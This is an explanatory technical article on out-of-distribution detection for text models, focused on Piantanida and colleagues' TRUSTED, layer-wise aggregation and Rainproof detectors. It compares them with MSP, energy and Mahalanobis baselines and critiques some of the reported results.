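# Pablo Piantanida's work on out-of-distribution detection for text and language models

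## The problem of unfamiliar text and how it was handled before 2022

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that a machine-learning system has received an input unlike its training data. Translation programs, chatbots and text classifiers learn from a fixed collection of examples, but users can type anything. A system that learned to translate Spanish into English may receive a sentence in Catalan, a closely related language, and will still produce some output. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, give two such cases. In one, the Catalan for "Last night we worked until 10 p.m." came back unchanged. In the other, "Austràlia no és Àustria" came back as "Austràlia is not Austria", which is nearly right.

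Pablo Piantanida is an information theorist who has co-written several papers on detecting such inputs. He is a full professor at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay, and directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems in Montréal, which joins French and Québec institutions. He also holds adjunct posts at McGill University and the École de technologie supérieure. Information theory supplies measures of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and much of his work applies them to neural networks. *Igeood* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, uses such measures to build an OOD detector. An older version of his profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute (*Pablo Piantanida*), gives his aim as rigorous techniques, based on information measures, for safe and trustworthy AI. The current version describes his subject as a set of decisions an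 AI system faces, including which evidence to trust and when to defer. Pierre Colombo is first author of their joint paper on TRUSTED, a detector that uses every layer of a text classifier. Maxime Darrin is first author of two others on text, one on Rainproof, a detector for text generators, and one on combining scores from separate layers.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsure

An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, where "distribution" means the probabilities with which different texts turn up. An input from the same distribution is in-distribution. A detector computes an anomaly score a(x) for each input x, a number that measures how unusual the input is, and flags the input when a(x) exceeds a threshold γ. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, describe what a deployed system receives as a mixture:

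p_test(x) = α · p_OOD(x) + (1 − α) · p_in(x)

They assume nothing about the share α of OOD inputs or what those inputs look like, because nobody can predict how incoming text will change. A designer therefore has to choose the threshold γ from in-distribution data alone, for example so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass.

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the output is wrong and whether the model is unsure are three separate questions. Both Catalan sentences were unfamiliar to the Spanish system, but only one output was useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, already treated errors and OOD inputs as two problems. (They also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).) Their classifier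 of film reviews misjudged 11.9% of test reviews from the same collection as its training data, so a model can be wrong on familiar input. It can also do well on unfamiliar input. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy was 93.8% on the film reviews and 94.4% on the Yelp reviews.

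The third property is how unsure the model is. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. One alternative to relying on a single probability is to check how stable the output is. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) ran each sentence through a German-English translation system several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They measured how much the translations disagreed using BLEU, a word-overlap score that usually compares a translation with a human one. They then mixed 3,000 German sentences with 3,000 Dutch ones, which the system had never learned to translate, and ranked them all by disagreement. Most of the German sentences fell in the half with less disagreement. The three properties occurred together in this test, since the Dutch was unfamiliar, its translations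 were mostly meaningless and the repeated runs disagreed, but the sentence about Austria shows that they don't always.

### The standard detectors

Before 2022, most detectors for text worked on classifiers built around an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa. An encoder processes a text in successive steps called layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, called the text's embedding at that layer. The classifier uses the last embedding to compute one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials. A detector can use the embeddings, the logits or the probabilities.

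The simplest option is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class probability, so a text whose top class gets 0.55 has a higher score than one whose top class gets 0.99. This needs no training data and no access to the model's internals. Its weakness is that softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns modest differences between them into near-certainty. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and logits of 5 and 0 give 0.993.

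Softmax also throws away the overall level of the logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities as 5 and 0. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Higher energy means a more unusual input. The logits 10 and 5 have an energy of about −10.0, while 5 and 0 have about −5.0, so energy separates the two cases. Liu and colleagues show the same thing with an image classifier. A photograph from its own test data and a picture of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that MSP loses this difference because, at T = 1, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and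 the highest logit tends to be high, so the two partly cancel.

The Mahalanobis distance goes one stage further back, to the embedding. It measures how far a new text's embedding lies from the mean of the training embeddings, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. For an embedding x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), the squared distance is

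d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16. The second point is farther in Mahalanobis distance because the data vary less in its direction, which puts it four standard deviations from the mean instead of two. Correlation also affects the distance. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) follows the trend of the data and has a squared distance of about 1.1, while (1, −1) goes against the trend and has a squared distance of 10.

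Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to neural classifiers. They computed one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each input by its distance to the nearest class. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the method on requests to dialogue assistants and studied why it worked. After training on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 intents, the embeddings of familiar requests formed tight clusters, one per intent, and so filled only a small part of the available space. Unfamiliar requests differed from them in directions where the training data barely vary. Because the method divides by the variance, even a small difference in those directions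 produces a large distance. Ordinary distance, which ignores variance, did far worse. The same encoder did not show this pattern without training on the task.

The method requires training data with a finite mean and a covariance matrix that has an inverse. The inverse doesn't exist if the data don't vary at all in some direction, as happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions. If the data barely vary in some direction, the inverse exists but depends on noise. The distance also measures rarity accurately only when the data are roughly Gaussian, forming a single bell-shaped cloud. If a class forms two separate clumps, its mean falls in the empty space between them, and a text that lands there is wrongly treated as normal.

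This helps to explain why detectors for text usually computed the distance on the last layer only. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by showing that a softmax classifier has the same mathematical form as one that assumes a Gaussian cloud for each class with a shared covariance. That argument concerns the embedding that feeds the classifier, so it gives no reason to expect Gaussian clouds in earlier layers. Still, using only the last layer was more a habit of the text literature than a rule. Lee and colleagues themselves combined distances from several layers of image classifiers, but they fitted the weights on validation samples containing abnormal inputs, which a designer without OOD examples cannot do.

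### How to score a detector

The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a working system must have one. The false positive rate (FPR) measures performance at a specific threshold. It is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues instead measure the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

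A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose it scores 100 OOD and 100 familiar inputs. 90 of the OOD inputs score above every familiar input, and the other 10 score above only half of the familiar inputs. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But to catch 95 of the 100 OOD inputs, the threshold has to be so low that half of the familiar inputs are flagged too.

Colombo and colleagues averaged each detector's results over 1,440 configurations of encoder, dataset and training run. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.897 with an FPR of 0.455, and the energy score reached 0.899 with 0.449, so the advantage that energy showed on images almost disappeared on text. The Mahalanobis distance on the last layer did better, at 0.938 and 0.198, but would still raise many false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. In a stream of 10,000 messages of which 100 are OOD, it would catch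 95 of them and also flag about 1,960 ordinary messages. Results varied widely across configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.237 for the Mahalanobis FPR.

Results on a single dataset can look much better. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR of 0.068 from the Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, against 0.971 and 0.116 from MSP. Some of the remaining errors came from bad labels. For example, the test set labeled "give me the weather forecast for today" as OOD although the assistant had a weather intent. Others were real errors, such as accepting requests to read text messages, which the assistant could send but not read.

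### Background and meaning

Much of this variation depends on what makes the text unfamiliar. Arora and colleagues divided the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the label, and background features, which do not. In a review, for example, the words that express praise are semantic features, while whether the review is about a film or a book is a background feature. A new topic category or an unsupported request is a semantic shift, and a change of genre or style is a background shift.

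They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. One was MSP, from a RoBERTa classifier. The other used GPT-2, a language model that they trained further on the in-distribution texts, and treated a text as unusual when the model gave its words a low average probability. MSP won on both semantic pairs, and the likelihood detector won on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

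| In-distribution data | OOD data | Main shift | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, other topics | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four classes | Entries from ten other classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 |
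| Inference problems (MNLI) | Inference problems (RTE) | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

A classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text. Background features are by definition independent of the label, so they drop out of that probability, and a detector that uses only that probability cannot detect a change in them. A language model assigns a probability to every word, so it reacts to any change, including harmless ones. Accuracy rose slightly on the Yelp reviews in the third row, but the likelihood detector would have flagged nearly all of them. Those flags would have been correct by the definition of OOD but of no benefit to the user.

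The evidence for that half of the finding is thin, since it comes from only two semantic pairs, and the comparison left out both the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The finding that confidence scores miss OOD inputs has held up, however. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BART on the MNLI inference problems, where it reached 96.3% accuracy, and tested several confidence-based detectors on two other collections of sentence pairs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar inputs, the detectors passed more than 95% of the OOD inputs in one collection and more than 92% in the other, while a detector that flagged inputs at random would pass 95%. Li and colleagues also argue that distance-based detectors, which measure how far an embedding is from the training embeddings, will miss an OOD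 input if the classifier never learned the features that set it apart.

Likelihood can also fail on some kinds of text. Arora and colleagues also tried eight collections of deliberately awkward examples. In one, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of an otherwise ordinary sentence. Repetition is highly predictable for language models, so GPT-2 assigned these texts higher likelihood than the real ones, and the AUROC fell to 0.196, far worse than guessing.

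## Detectors that read every layer of a text classifier

Colombo and colleagues introduced the TRUSTED detector in 2022. Unlike the last-layer Mahalanobis detector, it averages a text's embeddings over all layers of the encoder and scores that average with a measure of centrality that requires no assumptions about the shape of the training data.

### How TRUSTED works

An encoder with L layers gives a text x the embeddings φ₁(x), …, φ_L(x). In BERT and its relatives these all have the same number of coordinates, so TRUSTED can average them one coordinate at a time:

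x̄ = (1/L) · Σ φₗ(x)

Next, the detector takes the training texts that the classifier assigns to the same class as x, averages their layers in the same way, and computes how central x̄ is among those averages. It flags x if the centrality is below a threshold.

The measure of centrality is a data depth, an idea that the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1975 to extend the median to several dimensions. Tukey's own version looks for the one direction in which a point appears most extreme. That search is slow, and approximations to it get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth avoids the search by averaging over many random directions u₁, …, u_K:

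D(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ min{ share of training points with uₖ·xᵢ ≤ uₖ·x, share with uₖ·xᵢ > uₖ·x }

Here u·x is the position of x along the direction u. For each direction, the formula counts how many training points lie on either side of the new point and keeps the smaller share. Suppose there are ten training points and two directions. Along one direction, 4 of the 10 lie below the new point and 6 above it, which gives 0.4. Along the other, none lies below it, which gives 0. The depth is the average, 0.2. The highest possible depth is 0.5, for a point with half the data on each side in every direction, and a point far outside the training data has a depth close to 0. Because depth is lower for more anomalous points, a detector has to reverse the sign of the depth to use it as an anomaly score.

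IRW depth only counts points, so it needs no mean or covariance matrix, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of the cube of that number. But it also doesn't measure how far outside the training points a new point lies. Once all the training points are on one side of the new point along a given direction, moving it further away in that direction doesn't change the count.

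### What the experiments found

Earlier papers often compared detectors on a single trained model. Colombo and colleagues showed that a detector's scores can change a lot between two saved copies of the same model, so they tested many copies. They took three general-purpose encoders, BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a specific classification task. The four tasks used film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), posts on twenty discussion topics (20 Newsgroups) and questions of six types (TREC). For each task, the OOD texts came from the other three datasets and four more collections, such as image captions. With three random seeds and five saved copies per run, they tested the 1,440 configurations mentioned earlier.

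| Embedding | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR | IRW AUROC | IRW FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.938 | 0.198 | 0.926 | 0.378 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 0.904 | 0.289 | 0.961 | 0.191 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.812 | 0.402 | 0.970 (TRUSTED) | 0.154 (TRUSTED) |

Averaging the layers and replacing the Mahalanobis distance with IRW help only when combined. IRW does worse than the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer, and averaging the layers makes the Mahalanobis distance much worse. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged embeddings are further from Gaussian, which would hurt only the Mahalanobis distance. They did not test this directly, but a larger covariance matrix can't be the reason, because the average has no more coordinates than a single layer.

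The gain in practice is moderate. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages of which 100 are OOD, TRUSTED would wrongly flag about 1,520 ordinary messages, compared with 1,960 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. It's unclear how much of the gain requires the early layers. When Colombo and colleagues applied IRW to one combination of only the last layer and the logits, they got an AUROC of 0.959 and an FPR of 0.155, almost the same FPR as TRUSTED. The AUROC varied more across configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.100, compared with 0.040 for TRUSTED.

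Most of TRUSTED's improvement came on classifiers trained on film reviews, where it raised the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.938 for SST-2 and from 0.933 to 0.986 for IMDB. On 20 Newsgroups the gain was only 0.008. On TREC the Mahalanobis distance did better than TRUSTED, with an AUROC of 0.990 against 0.976 and an FPR of 0.044 against 0.122. SST-2 remained difficult for every detector, and even TRUSTED had an FPR of 0.307 there. This may be partly because Colombo and colleagues counted IMDB and SST-2 as OOD for each other, although both contain film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. The benchmark they built on excludes that pair.

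TRUSTED's performance also depended on the encoder. RoBERTa was on average the most accurate at the classification tasks, but TRUSTED performed worst with it, with an AUROC of 0.963 compared with 0.974 for BERT. Colombo and colleagues recommend BERT or DistilBERT where detection is important, even if classification is somewhat less accurate.

### What fine-tuning does to detection

Colombo and colleagues also tracked how detection changes during training, using copies of each model saved at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 steps. Most models had learned their task after about 3,000 steps, but longer training made detection worse, and the FPR suffered more than the AUROC. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which overtook TRUSTED on that encoder after 10,000 steps. They recommend stopping training early.

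In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa as released, without fine-tuning. They used the in-distribution texts only to compute class means and a covariance matrix, then scored new texts by Mahalanobis distance. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the AUROC was 1.000 on six OOD datasets and 0.990 on a seventh. After standard fine-tuning, the same method's AUROC ranged from 0.945 to 0.981.

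Five of those seven OOD datasets also appear in the TRUSTED benchmark, where TRUSTED averaged 0.968 for RoBERTa classifiers trained on 20 Newsgroups. The two sets of tests differ, but they suggest that an older distance on an encoder without fine-tuning does at least as well as TRUSTED for pairs like these. This approach requires a second encoder, because a system still needs the fine-tuned one to classify text.

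The result reverses when the OOD texts come from the same source and differ only in topic. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by category, treating some categories as familiar and the rest as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.550 without fine-tuning, close to chance, and 0.877 with it. They attribute both results to how the embeddings cluster. A general-purpose encoder places all texts from one source close together, so it separates sources well but topics badly. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per class, and texts from other sources then fall between these clusters, closer to the familiar data than before.

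Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off on eight pairs of datasets. On background shifts, fine-tuning lowered the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.933 to 0.723. On semantic shifts, it raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.885.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues checked what information the embeddings kept during training. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone nearly separates them. As RoBERTa learned to classify SST-2 reviews, its embeddings became less useful for predicting a sentence's length or noticing disturbed word order, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell at the same time. This is only a correlation, so they also tried training methods that protect the original features.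 With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the detector missed 81% of the OOD texts in the background pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, 60% with the best protective method, and 30% without fine-tuning. Protection helped, as their explanation predicts, but it recovered less than half of the loss and made detection of new classes somewhat worse.

GNOME, the detector proposed by Chen and colleagues, computes the Mahalanobis distance in both the original and the fine-tuned encoder, puts the two distances on a common scale and averages them. Its miss rate on OOD texts was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method. TRUSTED may get a similar benefit from a single encoder, because it averages over layers. If fine-tuning changes the early layers less than the late ones, that average keeps some of the general features. However, neither Chen and colleagues nor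 Uppaal and colleagues report testing TRUSTED, and its own benchmark has no pair in which the OOD texts are new classes from the same dataset as the in-distribution texts.

### Scoring each layer separately

Averaging the embeddings mixes the layers before the detector computes any score. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, kept the layers apart. When they ran standard detectors on each layer of a classifier trained on SST-2, the best layer changed with the OOD dataset and was rarely the last one. A designer who doesn't know what unfamiliar text will arrive can't choose the right layer in advance, so their method uses all of them:

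1. Compute the embedding of the new text, and of every training text, at each layer.
2. Compute an ordinary anomaly score at each layer, usually one per class.
3. For each class, treat the list of layer scores as a new data point, and use an anomaly detector to compare it with the lists that training texts of that class produce. Keep the lowest result over the classes, since a familiar text should fit at least one class.
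4. Flag the text if this final score exceeds a threshold.

The training texts' lists form the reference set, which lets the detector detect an unusual pattern of scores as well as unusually high ones. Suppose familiar texts typically score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three layers, and a new text scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both average 0.4, so averaging would miss the difference, but comparing the full lists would show it.

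Darrin and colleagues tried three scores in the second step: the Mahalanobis distance, IRW depth, and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares the new embedding with each training embedding by angle and keeps the closest match, regardless of class. In the third step they used the same three measures and two general-purpose anomaly detectors, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest, which is lower for unusual points. The local outlier factor checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. The whole procedure adds at most a few milliseconds per text. The added memory use is a bigger drawback, because the system has to store a fitted score for every layer.

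To test the method, they assembled MILTOOD-C, a benchmark of 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. The tasks have between 2 and 150 classes, compared with at most 20 in the TRUSTED benchmark. Each of the roughly 180 pairs combines two datasets in the same language, because every detector easily caught a change of language. As in the TRUSTED benchmark, the OOD texts come from a different dataset, so the results give little evidence of how well the detectors catch new classes within one source. One pair is impossible to separate because it pairs TREC with a version of TREC that sorts the same questions into 50 finer classes.

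The table gives average AUROCs for the main combinations. The "best single layer" column is for an oracle, a hypothetical detector that always uses the layer that works best for each pair.

| Score on each layer | Last layer only | Combined by isolation forest | Combined by IRW | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
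| IRW depth | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Combining cosine similarity scores with IRW worked best, with an FPR of 0.02, compared with 0.22 for cosine similarity on the last layer. It beat the oracle, which can use only one layer at a time. Of the 15 combinations that use a reference set, only this one and cosine similarity combined by cosine similarity beat the oracle. IRW combined the other two scores poorly. The isolation forest was the most versatile combiner, improving on the last layer for all three scores and coming within 0.03 of the oracle each time.

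The value of combining layers seems to depend on the kind of model. An earlier and longer version of the paper, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), includes a test on an image classifier in which the last layer always did very well, so combining layers could add little. The text results all come from encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa and may not carry over to larger language models.

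### Why TRUSTED's recipe did badly on the new benchmark

Darrin and colleagues also ran IRW on averaged layers, as TRUSTED does. Its average AUROC was 0.74, far below the 0.970 that Colombo and colleagues reported. Harder data explain only part of the drop. On the four training datasets from the original paper, the method scored 0.87 (20 Newsgroups), 0.91 (IMDB), 0.77 (SST-2) and 0.72 (TREC), down from between 0.94 and 0.99. Some of the OOD datasets were new, but other detectors' scores fell much less between the two benchmarks. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance went from 0.938 to 0.92 and MSP from 0.897 to 0.83, while IRW on the last layer fell from 0.926 to 0.66. The rest of the drop seems to come from how the new experiments used IRW, whichever layers it was applied to.

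One known difference is that TRUSTED compares a text with the class that the classifier predicts, while the newer method considers every class and keeps the best fit. This is unlikely to explain the fall in AUROC, which was still 0.17 on SST-2, where there are only two classes. Colombo and colleagues had also compared the two rules for the Mahalanobis distance and found only a slight advantage for the predicted class.

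A sign error would explain more. The formula that Darrin and colleagues print for the IRW score is the depth itself, which is high for familiar texts, yet the method then takes the lowest value over the classes. If the code did this without first reversing the sign, it compared each text with the class that fits it worst. The results for the 50-class version of TREC are consistent with this, because every method that used the IRW scores without a reference set had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, which is what a detector gets when it gives all texts the same score. A class with a single training text would cause this, since the depth relative to one point is always 0, which would then be the lowest value for every text. The IRW scores did contain useful information, as an isolation forest working from them reached 0.88. Only the code could confirm this explanation. The detailed tables also need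 some caution, since those sorted by OOD dataset show AUROCs of around 0.5 or lower for nearly every method, which contradicts the other tables.

The paper also doesn't explain how the winning pair avoids matching a training text with itself. The pair's reference set records how similar each training text is to its closest match among the training texts. If a text can match itself, that similarity is 1 at every layer, and all the lists in the reference set are identical. A working version has to exclude such matches or use separate texts.

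### How the winning pair was chosen

Darrin and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no OOD examples to fit a detector. But they identified the best combination from its results on the benchmark's OOD texts, and they describe no separate data for making that choice. A designer without OOD examples would have had to pick a combination without knowing how well each one detects OOD texts. The 15 combinations with a reference set average about 0.89, below the 0.92 of the plain Mahalanobis distance on the last layer.

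The appendix to the longer version shows how such a choice can go wrong. One variant computed IRW scores and then ran the Mahalanobis distance on all layers and classes at once. It matched the overall winner on the English datasets, with an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.03, but its AUROC was 0.60 on the French datasets and 0.65 on the German ones. The winning pair performed well in all four languages, so its lead is probably more than luck, but it would take a test on new datasets to show that 0.99 is a realistic expectation. The isolation forest looks like a safer choice because it improved every score, though it beat the last layer by only 0.02 for the Mahalanobis distance and for cosine similarity.

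## Rainproof and the detection of unfamiliar input to text generators

A text generator writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Each step is a classification with about a hundred times as many classes as an ordinary classifier has. Several tokens may be equally acceptable, so a low top probability can simply mean that there are many ways to continue the sentence.

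A text generator has no small set of classes, so the Mahalanobis distance has to treat all the training texts as one group. In the Rainproof paper, Darrin and colleagues plotted translation models' sentence embeddings and found several separate clusters, so the distance from a single mean can be misleading. The embeddings may also be unavailable, because companies often offer a model only through an interface that returns its output.

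Rainproof therefore uses only the next-token probabilities. Darrin and colleagues presented the revised version at the EMNLP conference in December 2023. They describe the setting as a black box, but Rainproof needs the probability of every token at every step. Many commercial interfaces return only the text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so the method mostly suits people who run the model themselves.

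### Comparing each step with a uniform distribution

The simpler version of Rainproof needs no training data. At each step t of the output, it measures how far the next-token distribution pₜ is from the uniform distribution u, which gives every token the same probability. It then averages the result over the n tokens of the output:

a(x) = (1/n) · Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ u)

Darrin and colleagues tried two choices for D. One is the Rényi divergence:

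D_α(p ‖ q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α · qᵢ^(1−α)

The parameter α, a positive number other than 1, controls how much unlikely tokens count. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where likely tokens dominate. A smaller α gives more weight to the thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities. As α approaches 0, the result depends only on which tokens have a probability above zero.

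The other choice is the Fisher-Rao distance, which has no parameter. It is the length of the shortest path between two distributions in a geometry based on Fisher information, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1:

FR(p, q) = (2/π) · arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

With a vocabulary of four tokens, u gives each token a probability of 0.25. For the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.25) + 3 · 0.1 · log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares this distribution with three others.

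| Next-token distribution | Top probability | Kullback-Leibler | Rényi, α = 0.5 | Fisher-Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.67 |

MSP gives the two middle rows the same score because it uses only the top probability. In the second row the model spreads probability across all four tokens, while in the third it gives two of them almost none. From the second row to the third, the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5 almost triples and the Kullback-Leibler divergence rises by about 70%.

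All three measures rise as the model becomes more certain. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the score equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the average entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Yet Darrin and colleagues describe the score as the model's average uncertainty and treat a high score as a sign that the input is OOD. That rule, taken literally, would flag the inputs on which the model is most certain.

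The introduction, however, describes the same quantity as a measure of normality, and the appendix defines the AUROC as the probability that a familiar input gets the higher score. The reported scores also correlate negatively with translation quality, even among familiar sentences, where more confident translations should generally be better. The experiments most likely used the score with its sign reversed. If so, a working version should flag an input when the unreversed score is low, which means that the model spread its probability over many tokens.

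### Comparing the output with stored examples

The uniform distribution is an arbitrary standard, since no good translation produces anything close to it. With a reference set of familiar inputs, Rainproof can use the model's own normal behaviour as the standard:

1. Run the model on each reference input, average the next-token distributions over the whole output, and store the average.
2. Do the same for the new input, which gives an average distribution p̄(x).
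3. Compute the divergence between p̄(x) and every stored average, and keep the smallest value as the anomaly score.
4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Information projection means finding the member of a set that is closest to a given distribution. The sign is not a problem here, because a large divergence from every stored example does mean that the input is unusual. A person can also inspect the nearest example. For the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria", the nearest example was the Spanish "La vida no es fácil" ("Life isn't easy"), which has a similar structure, and the score was 0.82. For the sentence about working until 10 p.m., the nearest example was an unrelated Spanish idiom, and the score was 1.23.

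The two versions of Rainproof average different things. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the model produces the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and then (0.1, 0.9). Without references, Rainproof scores each step separately and then averages the scores, so the result reflects that the model was fairly certain both times. With references, it first averages the two distributions to (0.5, 0.5), which hides that certainty. The averaged distribution shows roughly which words the model gave high probability, so this version should be better at detecting a change of subject than a loss of confidence.

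### Results on LOFTER

To test Rainproof, Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark called LOFTER with three kinds of shift. For language shifts, they used small models that translate Spanish, German or Dutch into English, and took the familiar sentences from Tatoeba, a collection of translated everyday sentences. They gave the Spanish model Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model Dutch and French, and the Dutch model Afrikaans. For domain shifts, they gave the Spanish and German models medical documents and parliamentary proceedings in the language each model translates from.

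Rainproof tested the dialogue shifts on DialoGPT, a chatbot model fine-tuned on MultiWOZ. MultiWOZ is a set of conversations in which one person plays an assistant that helps with tasks such as bookings. The OOD inputs came from phone calls, meetings, small talk and scripted scenes.

The table gives the AUROC for each kind of shift, with the FPR in brackets. For MSP and energy, Rainproof averages the usual scores over the output tokens. In the translation tests, the Mahalanobis distance uses the encoder's last layer.

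| Detector | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainproof without references, Rényi | 0.95 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.62) | 0.79 (0.64) |
| Rainproof without references, Fisher-Rao | 0.93 (0.28) | 0.81 (0.67) | 0.76 (0.68) |
| Energy score | 0.89 (0.44) | 0.79 (0.78) | 0.65 (0.76) |
| MSP | 0.87 (0.44) | 0.79 (0.77) | 0.66 (0.72) |
| Rainproof with references, Rényi | 0.88 (0.34) | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.86 (0.52) |
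| Rainproof with references, Fisher-Rao | 0.88 (0.35) | 0.81 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.75) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 (0.26) | 0.78 (0.59) | 0.84 (0.55) |

Rainproof with the Rényi divergence had the best AUROC for every kind of shift, but which version was best depended on the shift. Using references lowered the AUROC on language shifts and raised it on dialogue, which fits the idea that averaged distributions mostly reflect the subject of the output. A designer who doesn't know which shift to expect therefore can't tell in advance whether to use references. On dialogue, Rainproof's lead over the Mahalanobis distance was small and its FPR was still 0.52, so a chatbot that had to catch 95% of the unfamiliar conversations would also interrupt about half of the normal ones.

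Scores also varied widely around the language average. Rainproof without references separated Dutch from German, and French from both German and Spanish, almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00. It scored 0.95 on Portuguese, 0.91 on Catalan and 0.87 on Afrikaans. The FPR for Afrikaans was 0.67, compared with the average of 0.25. The French texts were also news articles, so they differed from the everyday sentences in genre as well as language. A system could instead run a separate program to identify each sentence's language, but LOFTER doesn't include one as a baseline.

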